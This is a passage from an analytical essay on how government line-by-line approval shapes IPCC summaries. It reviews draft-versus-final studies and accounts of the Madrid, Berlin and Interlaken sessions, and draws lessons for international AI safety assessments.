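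Real governments do not decide independently. If the 195 always acted in ten blocs, each with a 1% chance of objecting, the sentence would pass untouched about 90% of the time. Governments also differ greatly in how much they take part. In preliminary data on written comments on the draft of the IPCC's 2022 mitigation summary, Bayer and Crippa counted 42 commenting countries, so about 150 member governments sent nothing. Any one of the 42 had a 23% chance of making a substantive comment on a given paragraph, so the average paragraph drew comments from nearly ten countries. Many of these comments are not objections, and authors revise the draft before the plenary, so 23% is not an estimate of how often governments use their veto. But the figures suggest that a few dozen active governments do most of the editing.

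The model also counts every objection as a loss, but delegates who object usually bargain over wording, so a sentence is more often weakened than removed. Sometimes the new wording is better. Authors can also refuse changes because, according to *Governmental Approval*, the IPCC would face severe criticism if delegates altered a statement without the authors' consent. The 14% therefore measures how exposed a sentence is to objections, not how much candour it loses.

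### Softening in advance

A government can affect a sentence without objecting to it. Before the plenary, IPCC authors and elected officials search government comments for "red lines", the positions a government will not give up. *Governmental Approval* acknowledges that this may lead to self-censorship, although authors sometimes keep the sentence and defend it.

Softening in advance is hard to study because it leaves no edit behind. On the scale used above, suppose the evidence supports an 8, but the authors expect delegates to cut an 8 to a 5 and so write a 5 from the start. The delegates then change nothing, and a comparison of the draft with the approved text shows no loss. The more governments have intimidated the authors, the fewer changes this comparison will show. Authors could also write a 10 in the hope of ending up with an 8, in which case the comparison would exaggerate the damage.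 To detect either tactic, researchers have to interview authors or compare the draft with something outside the process, such as the published literature.

Patt (1997), in *Assessing Extreme Outcomes*, predicted which findings are most likely to disappear this way. People judge very small probabilities badly, and may exaggerate or dismiss a tiny risk depending on how it is presented. Patt reasoned that assessors who need agreement will avoid such risks because any mention invites controversy, while staff who advise a decision-maker will try to explain them and advocates will try to exploit them. He tested this on how climate assessments treated a possible rapid collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which scientists considered very unlikely but which could raise sea levels by several metres. The treatment varied with the type of assessment as he expected, and one volume of the IPCC's second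 assessment did not discuss the collapse at all. His sample was small and covered a single risk. If he is right, though, AI assessments are especially vulnerable, because the likelihood of some of the most serious harms they consider is also the hardest for experts to estimate.

Authors who expect objections do not always back down. *Changing climate change* studies the carbon budget, which is the total amount of carbon dioxide the world can emit while staying within a given temperature limit. It describes how authors learned from review comments and rumours that some governments disliked the idea, and strengthened the chapter sentence by sentence in response. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil still opposed references to cumulative emissions in the 2013 summary, but the references stayed in, reportedly as the last part that delegates approved.

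Governments may also benefit from authors' ambitions. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, found that IPCC authors accepted comments more often from the government of the country where they worked. Authors employed directly by governments did not show this favouritism, which suggests that direct pressure is not the cause. Crippa and Bayer suggest career incentives instead, since governments make prestigious appointments and fund research. But when they surveyed 225 IPCC authors and randomly varied which government had supposedly sent a comment, they found no effect. They argue that authors favour their own government only when they decide as a team and can justify the choice by pointing to the full report. Career incentives may also matter less than they think. Either way, authors handle these comments before the plenary starts,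 so abolishing line-by-line approval would not remove the bias.

### Trusting a chair, or a panel

Giving the chair the final say, as the AI Safety Report does, removes governments' veto and makes it easier to keep an unwelcome finding. It also makes the report depend heavily on trust in one person. If readers judge credibility by who took part, a respected chair makes the whole report more believable, but a government that thinks the chair is biased has reason to discount all of it, and there is no endorsement by other governments to change its mind. Removing the veto also removes a way for governments to block the chair's mistakes.

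Such a chair still has some incentive to soften the text to keep governments' support for the next edition. This incentive is probably weaker than it would be under government approval, because no single government can block a sentence.

A panel spreads trust among more people but can bring back the pressure to compromise. If all 40 members of the UN AI panel had to agree, and each had an independent 1% chance of objecting, a sentence would pass unchanged about 67% of the time. Under the majority rule that Bengio described, no single member can block a sentence, but members who want to appear united may still bargain as if everyone had a veto. The panel's first report contains no dissenting statements, which is as consistent with this kind of bargaining as with real agreement.

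Scientists may also be cautious when no government is involved. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) argues that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Their professional norms favour restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, and they expect harsher criticism for a false alarm than for a missed danger. The IPCC's fourth assessment projected a sea level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. This range left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets because models could not predict it reliably. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres. Several scientists who wrote the assessment told interviewers that they had made the best judgement they could with the information they had, which may be true.

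Brysse and colleagues suspect that this caution is stronger in groups than in individuals, but they call for more research. The sea level case cannot show what authors would do with full control, because they knew that governments would have to approve the summary. A better example is NASA in 1992, where scientists did not need a plenary of governments to approve what they told the public. They warned that a large ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. When a warm late winter prevented it, newspapers accused them of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell".

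AI researchers may not lean in the same direction. That depends on whether false alarms or false reassurance would harm them more, which could differ between a university and an AI company. A group's tendency to settle on what all its members can sign is more likely to carry over to AI assessments, since it doesn't depend on the subject.

### Predictions that evidence can check

The arguments for and against approval lead to different expectations about four things that researchers can observe.

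| What to observe | If approval mostly helps | If approval mostly weakens the text |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of edits | Delegates add definitions and explanations, and strengthen claims about as often as they weaken them | Delegates make claims vaguer or delete them, especially where a finding is costly to some government |
| Which governments get their way | Those with the better scientific argument, whatever their interests | Those with the most to lose from a finding |
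| Whether approving governments later stand by the text | They dispute approved findings less than findings that appear only in the chapters, even when both are inconvenient | They dispute or ignore inconvenient findings whether or not they approved them |
| Whether governments use unapproved reports less | They do, even when the reports are equally relevant and timely | They use relevant and timely reports with or without approval |

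Crippa and Bayer's argument also implies that countries that supply many authors should do well even when they have little to lose. The United States and Germany both supply many authors and send active delegations, so researchers testing this would need to separate success in the written review from success in the plenary.

A lack of edits is the hardest result to interpret, because governments may have accepted a candid draft or the authors may have already softened it. Comparing approved reports with unapproved ones is difficult for a different reason: bodies that require approval also tend to be older and to serve a treaty, and either of these could lead governments to use their reports more.

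## Comparing drafts with approved texts: what governments change

The IPCC publishes its drafts, so researchers can compare the summary that governments received with the one they approved. Two groups have done this on a large scale, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One found that the summaries grew longer and in some respects clearer, and concluded that approval added value. The other found that governments try hardest to change the text where they have the most at stake, and that authors favour comments from their home government.

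### Longer summaries, with some large cuts

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) covers all eight summaries from the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments. It compares the draft that governments received for their last round of written comments with the final version, excluding words in figures and tables. Every summary grew, by between 17% (the 2007 summary on impacts) and 53% (the 2007 summary on mitigation). The average length rose from 5,572 to 7,270 words in the fourth assessment and from 8,309 to 10,518 in the fifth.

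A summary can grow overall and still lose important material, so Mach and colleagues also divided the number of words deleted by the number added. In six summaries the ratio was between 0.07 and 0.17. It was much higher in the 2007 summary on impacts (0.47) and the 2014 summary on mitigation (0.33), both of which governments approved in unusually tense meetings. Mach and colleagues think the tension may have caused the cuts. They also suggest that authors had already rewritten these drafts heavily before the meetings, which made the text harder to review there and contributed to the tension.

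They then measured what happened to passages in the fifth assessment that were politically sensitive.

| Passage | Words in draft | Words in final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature | 132 | 217 | +64% |
| The apparent pause in warming | 54 | 128 | +137% |
| Cumulative emissions | 145 | 275 | +90% |
| Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 | +129% |
| Transformation (fundamental change in response to climate change) | 163 | 153 | −6% |
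| Box on the climate treaty's objective, impacts summary | 445 | 593 | +33% |
| Approaches to mitigation, including ethics | 911 | 1,027 | +13% |
| International cooperation on mitigation | 677 | 233 | −66% |
| Box on the climate treaty's objective, synthesis report | 156 | 0 | −100% |

Most of these passages grew, some by far more than the summaries as a whole. The passage on cumulative emissions nearly doubled, although it contained the carbon budget that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed. But word counts don't show whether the added text explains a finding or qualifies it. The longer passage on the apparent pause in warming may have helped readers understand why a short run of temperatures is a poor guide to the long-term trend, or it may have given a minor point more prominence than it deserved.

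The cuts are easier to interpret. The mitigation summary lost two-thirds of its section on international cooperation, along with three figures and ten figure panels that grouped countries' emissions by region or income. The synthesis report lost its box on the treaty's objective because delegates could not agree on it. The impacts summary kept a box on the same subject after long discussions, which suggests that governments can sometimes agree on sensitive topics. Mach and colleagues attribute some of the difference to how the scientists chairing each meeting managed it. They concede that extensive cuts may politicise or distort a summary by narrowing its scope and upsetting its balance.

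For seven of the eight summaries, the comparison covered only the government draft and the final text, so the totals for these seven combine the authors' changes before the plenary with the changes made during it.

### Who changed the 2014 impacts summary

For the fifth assessment's summary on impacts, Mach and colleagues also had the intermediate version, so they could separate changes made before the plenary from those made during it. They counted 886 revisions, dividing changes as finely as they could, so one sentence might contain several. Authors made 598 of the revisions before the plenary, in response to written comments. The other 288, about a third, came from the plenary.

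Mach and colleagues then assigned each revision up to two purposes from a list of 11. Clarity and scientific rigour accounted for 38% of the purposes before the plenary but 23% during it. Policy relevance and more comprehensive examples rose from 14% to 30%. Changes of emphasis and balance, which they describe as nuances of expert judgement, rose from 12% to 17%. The share of the growth in length that occurred during the plenary, 46%, was larger than the plenary's share of the revisions. Delegates approved three long tables fairly quickly, perhaps because authors could easily add the examples delegates asked for.

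Mach and colleagues infer that meeting in person makes authors respond more fully to governments, and that this makes the summary more useful. The second inference is weaker, because they coded the purpose of each edit but did not test whether the edit achieved it. *Governmental Approval* is more sceptical and argues that governments may in some cases make IPCC reports irrelevant to policy.

The researchers were also close to the process they were judging. Christopher Field, one of the four, had co-chaired the working group that produced this summary, and co-chairs introduce the revisions in the plenary. He therefore helped to classify changes he had helped to make. He told Inside Climate News that the approval process was "a little jewel" (*Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*). Inside knowledge was useful for this study, since two versions of a sentence rarely show why somebody changed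 it. But a co-chair may remember a change as a clarification when an outsider would call it a concession. Mach and colleagues published their list of revisions with the purposes they assigned, so other researchers can check these judgements.

Their totals do not measure candour. They coded 34 of the plenary revisions as changes to the degree of qualification, one of 11 purposes, but that total does not separate added caveats from removed ones. A changed adjective also counts as much as a lost finding. The summary they coded had a low ratio of deletions to additions, 0.12. They did not code the revisions to the two summaries with the heaviest cuts, where a loss of candour is most likely.

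### Whether approval makes the text easier to read

Barkemeyer and colleagues, who found the summaries far harder to read than newspapers, also compared drafts with final texts. As Mach and colleagues describe it, this part of their study was a single figure, and they concluded that approval often made the summaries less readable. They used the Flesch Reading Ease score, for which the standard formula is:

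score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

If a delegate asks for a ten-word definition to be added to a sentence, the sentence's readability score falls by about ten points, assuming the new words are about as long as the others, even though readers may understand the sentence better.

Mach and colleagues also objected to how Barkemeyer and colleagues had prepared the texts. The chapter references that follow findings in IPCC summaries distort counts of words and sentences, although they aren't part of the prose. Only some of the files included text from figures and tables. When Mach and colleagues removed all this material, the Flesch score rose in four of the eight summaries. The measured effect of approval on readability therefore depends partly on how researchers clean the text.

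They added five measures from Coh-Metrix, a program that analyses features such as sentence structure and how well a text holds together. Links between sentences generally improved. Repetition of key words and ideas, which helps readers follow an argument, decreased in only one summary, and connecting words became less frequent in three. Sentence structure became simpler in only three. Approval seems to have made the summaries more coherent but often more complicated.

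Mach and colleagues also compared the summaries with World Bank reports and an American climate assessment that professional editors had worked on. The IPCC's summaries were about as readable on several measures, but all except the 2014 impacts summary used noticeably more abstract words. These documents are a fairer comparison than tabloids, which have a different purpose. The finding suggests that editors could remove some of the jargon without changing the approval rules.

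None of these scores can detect evasion. "Some risks may increase" is short and mostly uses simple words, but it conveys almost no information. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, co-written by a lead author of an IPCC chapter on health, suggests that IPCC authors may avoid clear statements after critical comments during the long review. That is one author's experience, but a readability formula could score the resulting loss of clarity as an improvement.

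Testing readers would be more informative. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* (2025) reports that surprisingly little is known about how well parliamentarians understand the summaries' key messages. Researchers could give some legislators the draft and others the approved text, then ask both groups to describe what they had read.

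### Which governments try to change the text

Political scientists Patrick Bayer and Lorenzo Crippa used the summary of the IPCC's 2022 volume on mitigation to test their argument about governments' incentives. Both their studies are conference papers, and neither seems to have appeared in a journal. In January 2026 they still listed the first as a working paper.

Bayer and Crippa (2025) analysed governments' written comments on the draft in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, the fuller version of that first study. Governments made 4,954 comments on 43 pages. After dropping those from the European Union and those they could not match to a passage, Bayer and Crippa had 4,347 comments from 42 countries. They divided the summary into 40 parts and counted how often each government commented on each part. These counts measure governments' attempts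 to influence the text, but not whether they succeeded.

Governments with more oil wealth per person commented more. An increase of one standard deviation above the average, a large but not extreme difference between countries, was associated with about 1.2 more comments on each part of the text (uncertainty range 0.3 to 2.2). The pattern held after controlling for the size of the economy, scientific output and other national characteristics. The simplest model predicted almost 13 comments per part for Saudi Arabia, but the range ran from under six to 29, so the model is a poor guide to how any one country behaves.

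The second test concerned which topics governments commented on. Governments with large industrial sectors were especially likely to comment on passages about capturing and storing carbon dioxide, a technology that could let some industries keep using fossil fuels. Governments with large farming sectors concentrated on agriculture and land use. In both cases, governments whose sector was one standard deviation larger were about 40 percentage points more likely to comment on the relevant passages. Countries that ate more beef also commented more on land use. Small island states also seemed more likely to comment on carbon capture, but this result was less certain.

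Governments can act in their national interest without being obstructive, as two comments on one sentence show. The draft said that reaching net zero emissions from industry would require, among other things, carbon capture "for remaining CO2", the emissions left over after other measures. Norway, an oil producer, asked the authors to delete those words, which would have removed a limit on the technology's role. Saint Lucia, a small island state, wanted at least a footnote about the technology's drawbacks. Both governments had an interest in the sentence, but only Saint Lucia asked for a more cautious account of the technology. Bayer and Crippa do not assume that governments comment in bad faith, and they point out that some want to correct global findings that overlook local conditions.

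The study's sample includes only governments that commented at least once, so it leaves out any oil producers that sent no comments. The study describes how the active governments divided their effort, but it does not explain why about 150 others did not comment.

It also covers only written comments. Bayer and Crippa's 2024 draft paper announced data on the line-by-line negotiations as well, but they used statistical models only for the comments. For the negotiations, they compared the wording of the draft summary, its authors' revision and the approved text. On a similarity scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the average paragraph scored 0.51 after the authors' revision and 0.39 after the plenary. As in the 2014 impacts summary, most of the rewriting happened before the delegates met. But these averages include only paragraphs that appear in all three versions, so they miss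 complete deletions.

### Whose comments succeed

In their January 2026 paper, Crippa and Bayer went on to examine whether comments changed the text. They kept 3,646 comments that each made a single point about a single passage and were not purely editorial. Two research assistants compared the draft with the authors' revision and recorded whether the authors had incorporated each comment and whether they had deleted anything in response. The assistants agreed 86% of the time on incorporation and 94% of the time on deletion. The authors incorporated 31% of the comments and deleted text in response to 8%.

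The summary cites the chapters behind each passage, so Crippa and Bayer could identify the authors responsible for answering each comment. They then calculated what share of these authors worked at universities in the commenting country. Their main model accounts for some governments writing better comments and some passages needing more changes. They used it to test whether the same government did better on passages where more of the responsible authors worked in its country.

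Governments were more likely to succeed when more of the author team came from their country. The model predicted a 43% chance of success for a government with no authors from its country and 63% for one with about a third of the team. In a passage on energy demand, academics at British universities made up 12% of the team, which added about nine percentage points to the British government's chances. The predicted chance of a deletion doubled from 4% to 8%, though the statistical evidence for deletions was weaker.

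Governments were no more likely to comment on passages that authors from their country were responsible for, so the result does not come from targeting friendly authors. It also disappeared for editorial comments, where favouritism would have little point. But the model doesn't fully rule out an innocent explanation. A country with many experts on energy demand probably also has officials who know the subject well, and their comments on it may be better than their comments on other subjects. Crippa and Bayer controlled for how long, readable and technical each comment was, but none of these measures whether the comment was right.

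In the survey experiment that found no effect of nationality, 167 authors made 966 decisions about invented comments. They accepted comments attributed to their home government about five percentage points less often than the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Crippa and Bayer estimate that they would have needed about 400 authors to detect an effect of that size. The experiment is therefore too small to refute the earlier result, but it doesn't support it. Crippa and Bayer developed their explanation of why the two results differ, which is based on authors deciding as a team, only after seeing the data.

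Governments could also do well with few or no authors from their own country, as Belgium and Saint Lucia did. Neither study tested whether governments with more to lose got more of what they wanted. The first shows that such governments try harder. The second compares each government with itself across different passages, so it cannot show whether oil producers succeed more often than island states. One oil producer, Norway, failed to get "for remaining CO2" removed at this stage.

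### Why the studies seem to disagree

An American comment on the 2022 draft helps explain the apparent conflict. A figure showed that solar panels and onshore wind turbines had about the same total capacity, but wind supplied twice the share of the world's electricity. The United States asked why and suggested explaining it in the caption. The authors added the explanation that wind produces about twice as much electricity as solar for the same installed capacity.

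Crippa and Bayer counted this as a comment that the authors accepted. Mach and colleagues would probably have classified the same revision as an improvement in clarity or explanation. Both descriptions are correct, because the American government got the change it wanted and the caption became more useful to everyone.

The two groups also make different assumptions about the draft. Crippa and Bayer treat it as roughly what a purely scientific summary would say, so they interpret a large number of accepted comments as a sign of political influence. Mach and colleagues treat it as a text that readers can help to improve. Neither assumption fits every sentence, because a draft can be scientifically sound but badly explained.

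The studies also covered different meetings and stages. Mach and colleagues traced a fairly calm approval in detail, while Bayer and Crippa chose the volume on mitigation, where findings bear most directly on national policies. The test of nationality covers only the stages before the plenary, so it provides no evidence about line-by-line approval itself, though authors already know at those stages that approval is coming.

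Counting revisions or accepted comments can also hide the few that matter most. Hai (2025), in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, reports that while governments were approving the sixth assessment, fossil fuel producers removed references to the need to phase out fossil fuels. One such deletion could make a summary less candid even if the other revisions included hundreds of helpful clarifications.

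The evidence therefore partly supports both predictions about approval. Delegates add explanations and examples, as its defenders expect, and some findings that go against governments' interests disappear, as its critics expect. But none of these studies systematically counted how many claims became stronger and how many weaker, which would be the most direct test.

### Errors and omissions

To tell which changes were mistakes, researchers would have to compare the draft and approved sentences with the chapter and the studies it cites. Counting stronger and weaker claims would not be enough. In one case, India asked the authors to delete the word "potential", and they did. Depending on the sentence, this could have removed a needless hedge or overstated a finding. Researchers could show both versions to independent experts, without revealing which came first, and ask which better fits the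 evidence.

Omissions from the draft are even harder to find. The comparisons start with the last draft sent to governments, so they miss anything that authors softened or dropped earlier. Researchers could find some of these changes in the earlier drafts and comments that the IPCC publishes, but those records would not show what authors were afraid to write in the first place.

The AI Safety Report also has a stage where government nominees comment and the writers revise. If two-thirds of the useful changes to an IPCC summary come from written comments, an AI assessment might get many of the same benefits without a plenary. But IPCC authors answer those comments knowing that the same governments can withhold consensus a few weeks later. Bengio's writers have no such reason to give way, so they may ignore more suggestions, both good and bad.

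Favouritism towards home governments could arise in AI assessments too. Bayer and Crippa list AI among the technical fields in which international bodies depend heavily on information from governments, which may make those bodies harder to shield from influence. The governments with most at stake would probably include those of countries with large AI developers, where many of the experts also work. To repeat Crippa and Bayer's test on the AI Safety Report, outsiders would need its drafts and its advisers' comments.

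## Inside the approval sessions: observers and participants

Researchers rely on people who were in the room to learn who asked for a change in the plenary, what the authors answered and why other governments agreed. For a recent session, the fullest record is the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023), which lists who proposed what. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, no media outlet other than the Bulletin may observe the proceedings. Social scientists have also watched sessions. *Inside the IPCC* (O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck, 2024) draws on more than 200 interviews, twelve meetings of authors and the online approval sessions of the sixth assessment.

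During a session, staff project the summary onto a large screen and highlight the sentence under discussion in yellow. The summary's authors join the chair on the podium, explain the evidence and respond to delegates' proposals. The highlight turns green once nobody objects and the chair brings down the gavel, or purple if the chair has "parked" the sentence for later. When the plenary cannot agree, the chair can set up a contact group or a huddle, which is a quick, informal conversation at the back of the hall or in a corridor.

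### Madrid, 1995: a "discernible" influence

In November 1995 governments met in Madrid to approve the physical science summary of the IPCC's second assessment. Its most important sentence concerned whether people were already changing the climate. Participants later recalled that the wording under discussion called the human influence "appreciable". Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, both large oil exporters, resisted, and delegates tried many other adjectives before agreeing on "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate".

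"Discernible" was weaker than "appreciable" because it meant only that the influence could be detected, not that it was large enough to matter. It may also have been more accurate. The sentence rested on chapter 8, which compared the observed pattern of climate change with the pattern expected from human activity. Such a comparison gives better evidence that an influence exists than of how large it is.

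Hughes reconstructs the Saudi delegation's tactics from participants' memoirs and later journalism. The delegation's leader, Mohammad Al Sabban, was also Saudi Arabia's chief negotiator in the UN climate talks. During the session, his delegation exchanged notes with Don Pearlman, a fossil fuel lobbyist. The Saudis missed the side meeting where other delegates worked out acceptable wording with the authors, then objected to the result in plenary. Ben Santer, the lead author of chapter 8, lost his temper and told them they could have raised these points in the side meeting. Al Sabban replied that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion".

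By then Saudi Arabia was isolated, and it withdrew its objection to the sentence rather than be the only country named in a footnote. The threat of a dissent note can therefore affect a negotiation even if nobody writes one. Deliberately missing a side meeting is harder to police, since small delegations often miss them because several take place at once.

Santer revised chapter 8 after the meeting, which led to a second dispute. In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, claimed in the *Wall Street Journal* that the IPCC had altered the chapter after its scientists had accepted it, and that the changes removed expressions of doubt. Santer and dozens of colleagues replied in the same newspaper that IPCC procedures required them to respond to comments from governments and reviewers, including those made in Madrid. They added that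 the published chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length.

Their answer is convincing about the rules, because the IPCC settles the summary before it finalises the chapters. But this order leaves authors open to suspicion. Even with the written list of changes that the IPCC now requires, readers cannot tell whether authors corrected a fault that a delegate had spotted or yielded to pressure.

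Saudi Arabia was still contesting this finding in 2021, though from a much weaker position. In *Part IV* of De Pryck and Hulme's (2022) book on the IPCC, O'Reilly recounts the online session on the sixth assessment's physical science summary. Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in the statement that humans had warmed the climate. The session's co-chair answered that this was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed. Delegates kept the claim but applied it to the "atmosphere, ocean, and land" instead of the "climate system", a narrower description that the evidence supported without qualification. Saudi Arabia accepted this. The German delegation, by contrast, argued that statements of fact did not need formal confidence labels.

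### Berlin, 2014: which countries belong together

The mitigation summary, which governments approved in Berlin in April 2014, lost the most of any summary in the fifth assessment. The draft contained figures showing emissions for groups of countries sorted by income. The UN climate treaty uses an older division between developed countries, listed in its Annex I, and all others. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, only the first group had to meet emissions targets. Governments were now negotiating its successor, the Paris Agreement, and were again debating which countries should have which duties. Grouping countries by income would have drawn attention to rising emissions in the larger developing economies.

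The written comments on the draft show that the dispute was developing before the Berlin session. Most of the comments Hughes reproduces do not identify the country, so she sorted them by the negotiating position they supported. One country on the developing countries' side asked the authors to delete the observation that "the Kyoto Protocol does not directly regulate the emissions of non-Annex I countries" and that these emissions had grown rapidly. Another pointed out that emissions had grown rapidly in the group as a whole but not in every country. China, which signed its comment, complained that the draft emphasised recent yearly emissions and neglected accumulated emissions and emissions per person.

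Developed countries also objected. One commenter said it was biased to state that these countries bore much of the causal responsibility for climate change, and cited a study that attributed 48% of emissions from 1850 to 2010 to developing countries. Another argued that broad groups such as "developed" and "developing" were of no use to policymakers. Several of these comments made a fair factual point, and each would also have moved the summary towards the commenter's position in the climate talks.

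In Berlin, a contact group worked on the income categories for three days without agreeing. Countries that opposed the categories said they were worried that policymakers would use the summary in the negotiations on the new agreement. Delegates then removed four figures, all the related paragraphs, and the references to the same material in the chapters. (Mach and colleagues counted the figures differently.) The passage on international cooperation also shrank. In the approved summary, the Kyoto Protocol merely "offers lessons" on matters such as participation and environmental effectiveness.

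Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had drafted the section on cooperation, protested in a letter to the IPCC's leadership, which he published on his blog with the deleted text. He wrote that in small, closed meetings, government representatives made their motives explicit and "worked to suppress text that might jeopardize their negotiating stances". Many of the delegates were also climate negotiators, so they were approving a description of a treaty system in which they represented a side.

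Other authors took the dispute to the journal *Science*, where they published the deleted figures. A commentary by David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi treated the figures as useful evidence lost to diplomacy. Some authors complained that the summary for policymakers had become a summary by policymakers. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha were more sympathetic to the governments. They called the grouping of countries "perhaps the single most contentious issue" because of its link to national commitments, and argued that no way of presenting such data is politically neutral. If so, a government that challenges a category may have a legitimate point.

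Dubash and his colleagues are right about the categories. Income thresholds are a choice, and Annex I is a list that diplomats drew up in 1992. But this is a better argument for printing two or three groupings side by side than for printing none. Because delegates could not agree on which grouping was fair, the summary included none, which suited the governments that least wanted anyone to re-examine the old division.

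An AI assessment that grouped countries, say by their access to computing power, could provoke the same dispute. The stakes would be lower for now, since no treaty assigns duties based on such groupings.

### Interlaken, 2023: adding, softening and blocking

Delegates in the Swiss town of Interlaken disputed the summary of the sixth assessment's synthesis report for a week, even though much of it came, often word for word, from texts that governments had already approved. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded what delegates said in plenary.

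One dispute was about the cost of renewable energy. Denmark, supported by Norway and Germany, asked the authors to add that electricity from solar panels and wind "is now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions". Saudi Arabia strongly opposed this. The authors suggested the wording that maintaining emission-intensive systems "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than switching to low-emission ones. India and Brazil thought even this version favoured developed countries because it did not mention feasibility, but the plenary approved it.

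The approved sentence is much vaguer than Denmark's and names neither fossil fuels nor the technologies that compete with them. But the text before the plenary had no sentence on the subject, so anyone comparing the two versions would see even this weak one as an improvement. Denmark and its allies had more success in a later paragraph, where delegates added wording on the large contribution that solar and wind could make to cutting emissions.

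A draft headline statement indicated that emissions from existing and planned fossil fuel infrastructure, such as power plants, would exceed the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C. The plenary accepted Saudi Arabia's proposal that the sentence refer to existing infrastructure "without additional abatement", meaning without further measures such as carbon capture. When the statement came back on Sunday, a reference to the budget for 2°C was also gone. Luxembourg and Germany asked why, and China opposed the deletion. The authors replied that a comparison with 2°C would need another sentence and that the text was balanced.

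The added condition is accurate, because capturing a plant's carbon dioxide would reduce its emissions. It also suits an oil exporter, because it points to a way to keep such plants running. The summary as a whole lost little, since the comparison with 2°C remained in a later paragraph, but people who read only the headlines would miss it.

Developing countries made the summary blunter on finance. India, with support from Saudi Arabia and Brazil, wanted it to mention developed countries' promise to provide 100 billion dollars a year for climate action by 2020. Brazil's delegate pointed out that developed countries had failed to keep the promise for the third year. At the insistence of developing countries, delegates approved a new sentence that embarrassed rich governments. It stated that the money reaching developing countries in 2018 had fallen short of the collective goal.

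The dispute in Berlin over responsibility also returned, and this time the plenary reached agreement. The draft gave only the emissions from 1990 to 2019. India and five other countries wanted the earlier period included, while New Zealand, the United States and Australia stressed how quickly emissions had risen since 1990. The authors confirmed that both figures were correct, and the summary now attributes 58% of historical carbon dioxide emissions to the years before 1990 and 42% to the years since.

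Two other decisions show how much depends on whether something is already in the draft. India asked to delete a sentence saying that the concentration of carbon dioxide was higher than at any time in at least two million years, but 19 governments objected and the sentence stayed. France wanted to add a figure tracing the path from emissions to warming. Fifteen governments supported it, but Saudi Arabia, India and China did not, and the figure stayed out. The consensus rule that protected the sentence also allowed three countries to block the figure. Authors therefore have considerable power through what they put in the first version, although this protection can fail, as it did in Berlin, when several determined governments hold out until time is short.

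### Who was still there on Sunday

The Interlaken meeting was due to end on Friday but closed at 7:35 on Sunday evening, 49 hours late, after delegates had worked around the clock. More than 650 people from 135 countries had registered, but by Saturday night many of those from developing countries had left because they could not change their flights. IPCC staff had offered to rebook them, but almost none could stay to the end. No African delegate was in the room when Brazil's delegate left on Sunday, and he told the plenary that no South American country would remain.

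The people who stayed agreed informally to change the text only where they had to, since it seemed unfair to add or remove important points while the countries concerned were absent. When the authors proposed replacing a list of especially vulnerable places, which included small island states, with a general reference to developing countries, Norway and others refused to remove the islands while so many of the islands' delegates were absent. By then fatigue was affecting the drafting. When China asked why "countries" had become "regions" in a paragraph on finance, an author answered that the team was as depleted as the delegates and could not remember.

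One author who spoke to O'Reilly and colleagues thought some governments used exhaustion as a tactic, holding everything up because they knew the others would eventually be desperate to finish. O'Reilly and colleagues conclude that authors made huge concessions in the last hours of both this session and the 2022 session on mitigation. In the public record of the final Sunday, however, governments tell one another to trust the authors' text. Both accounts may be right, because a revised sentence could already contain a concession by the time it returned to the plenary as the authors' own proposal.

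Governments have unequal capacity to participate even when no delegates have left. Hughes examined attendance at five sessions that approved synthesis reports between 1990 and 2023. On average, 111 governments attended, with 2.5 delegates each. But of the 177 countries that came at least once, 104 relied on a single delegate, who could not be in the plenary and a contact group at the same time or sit through consecutive nights. Only 42 countries attended all five sessions.

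A large delegation does not guarantee influence. Japan brought an average of 15 people but spoke far less in the sixth assessment than India, which averaged 2.8. In the three working group sessions of that assessment, the European Union and its members made 24% of the recorded interventions, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the United States 9%, about 59% in total.

Preparation matters more than the size of a delegation. Delegates who want to change a sentence need an argument from the chapters or the rules, and each volume has more than 1,000 pages. In an IPCC survey, 32% of the developing and transition countries that replied had not organised a national review of any product of the third or fourth assessment, compared with 13% of developed countries. Only 19 developing and transition countries replied, and Hughes suspects that the true share without a review is higher.

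Small countries can close some of this gap. Saint Kitts and Nevis first appeared on an attendance list for a synthesis report in the sixth assessment, when it sent four delegates, three of them from the research institute Climate Analytics. Together with Saint Lucia and Trinidad and Tobago, it made 6% of the recorded interventions at the working group sessions, twice China's share. These delegates often supported the authors, especially on the 1.5°C goal and on damage that countries cannot adapt to.

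Developing countries also have a reason to speak more at this stage. An author told O'Reilly and colleagues that developed countries can influence a report while their scientists are writing it, so other countries try to catch up at the approval session. The author suggested that the long interventions delegates from rich countries complain about result from how the IPCC recruits its authors.

Registration reached record levels when the sessions moved online in 2021 and 2022, but the same three dozen or so countries did most of the talking. The timetable suited Europe and Africa best, though Senegal later complained that poor connections had severely limited several African delegations.

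The UN AI panel avoids the problem of delegation size because its members have equal standing and represent nobody. But a member with a full-time job and no assistants can make less use of the right to attend every working group's meetings. In the AI Safety Report, the advisers' influence likewise depends on how much time they or their ministries can spend on a draft.

### A struggle over meaning, and a shared text

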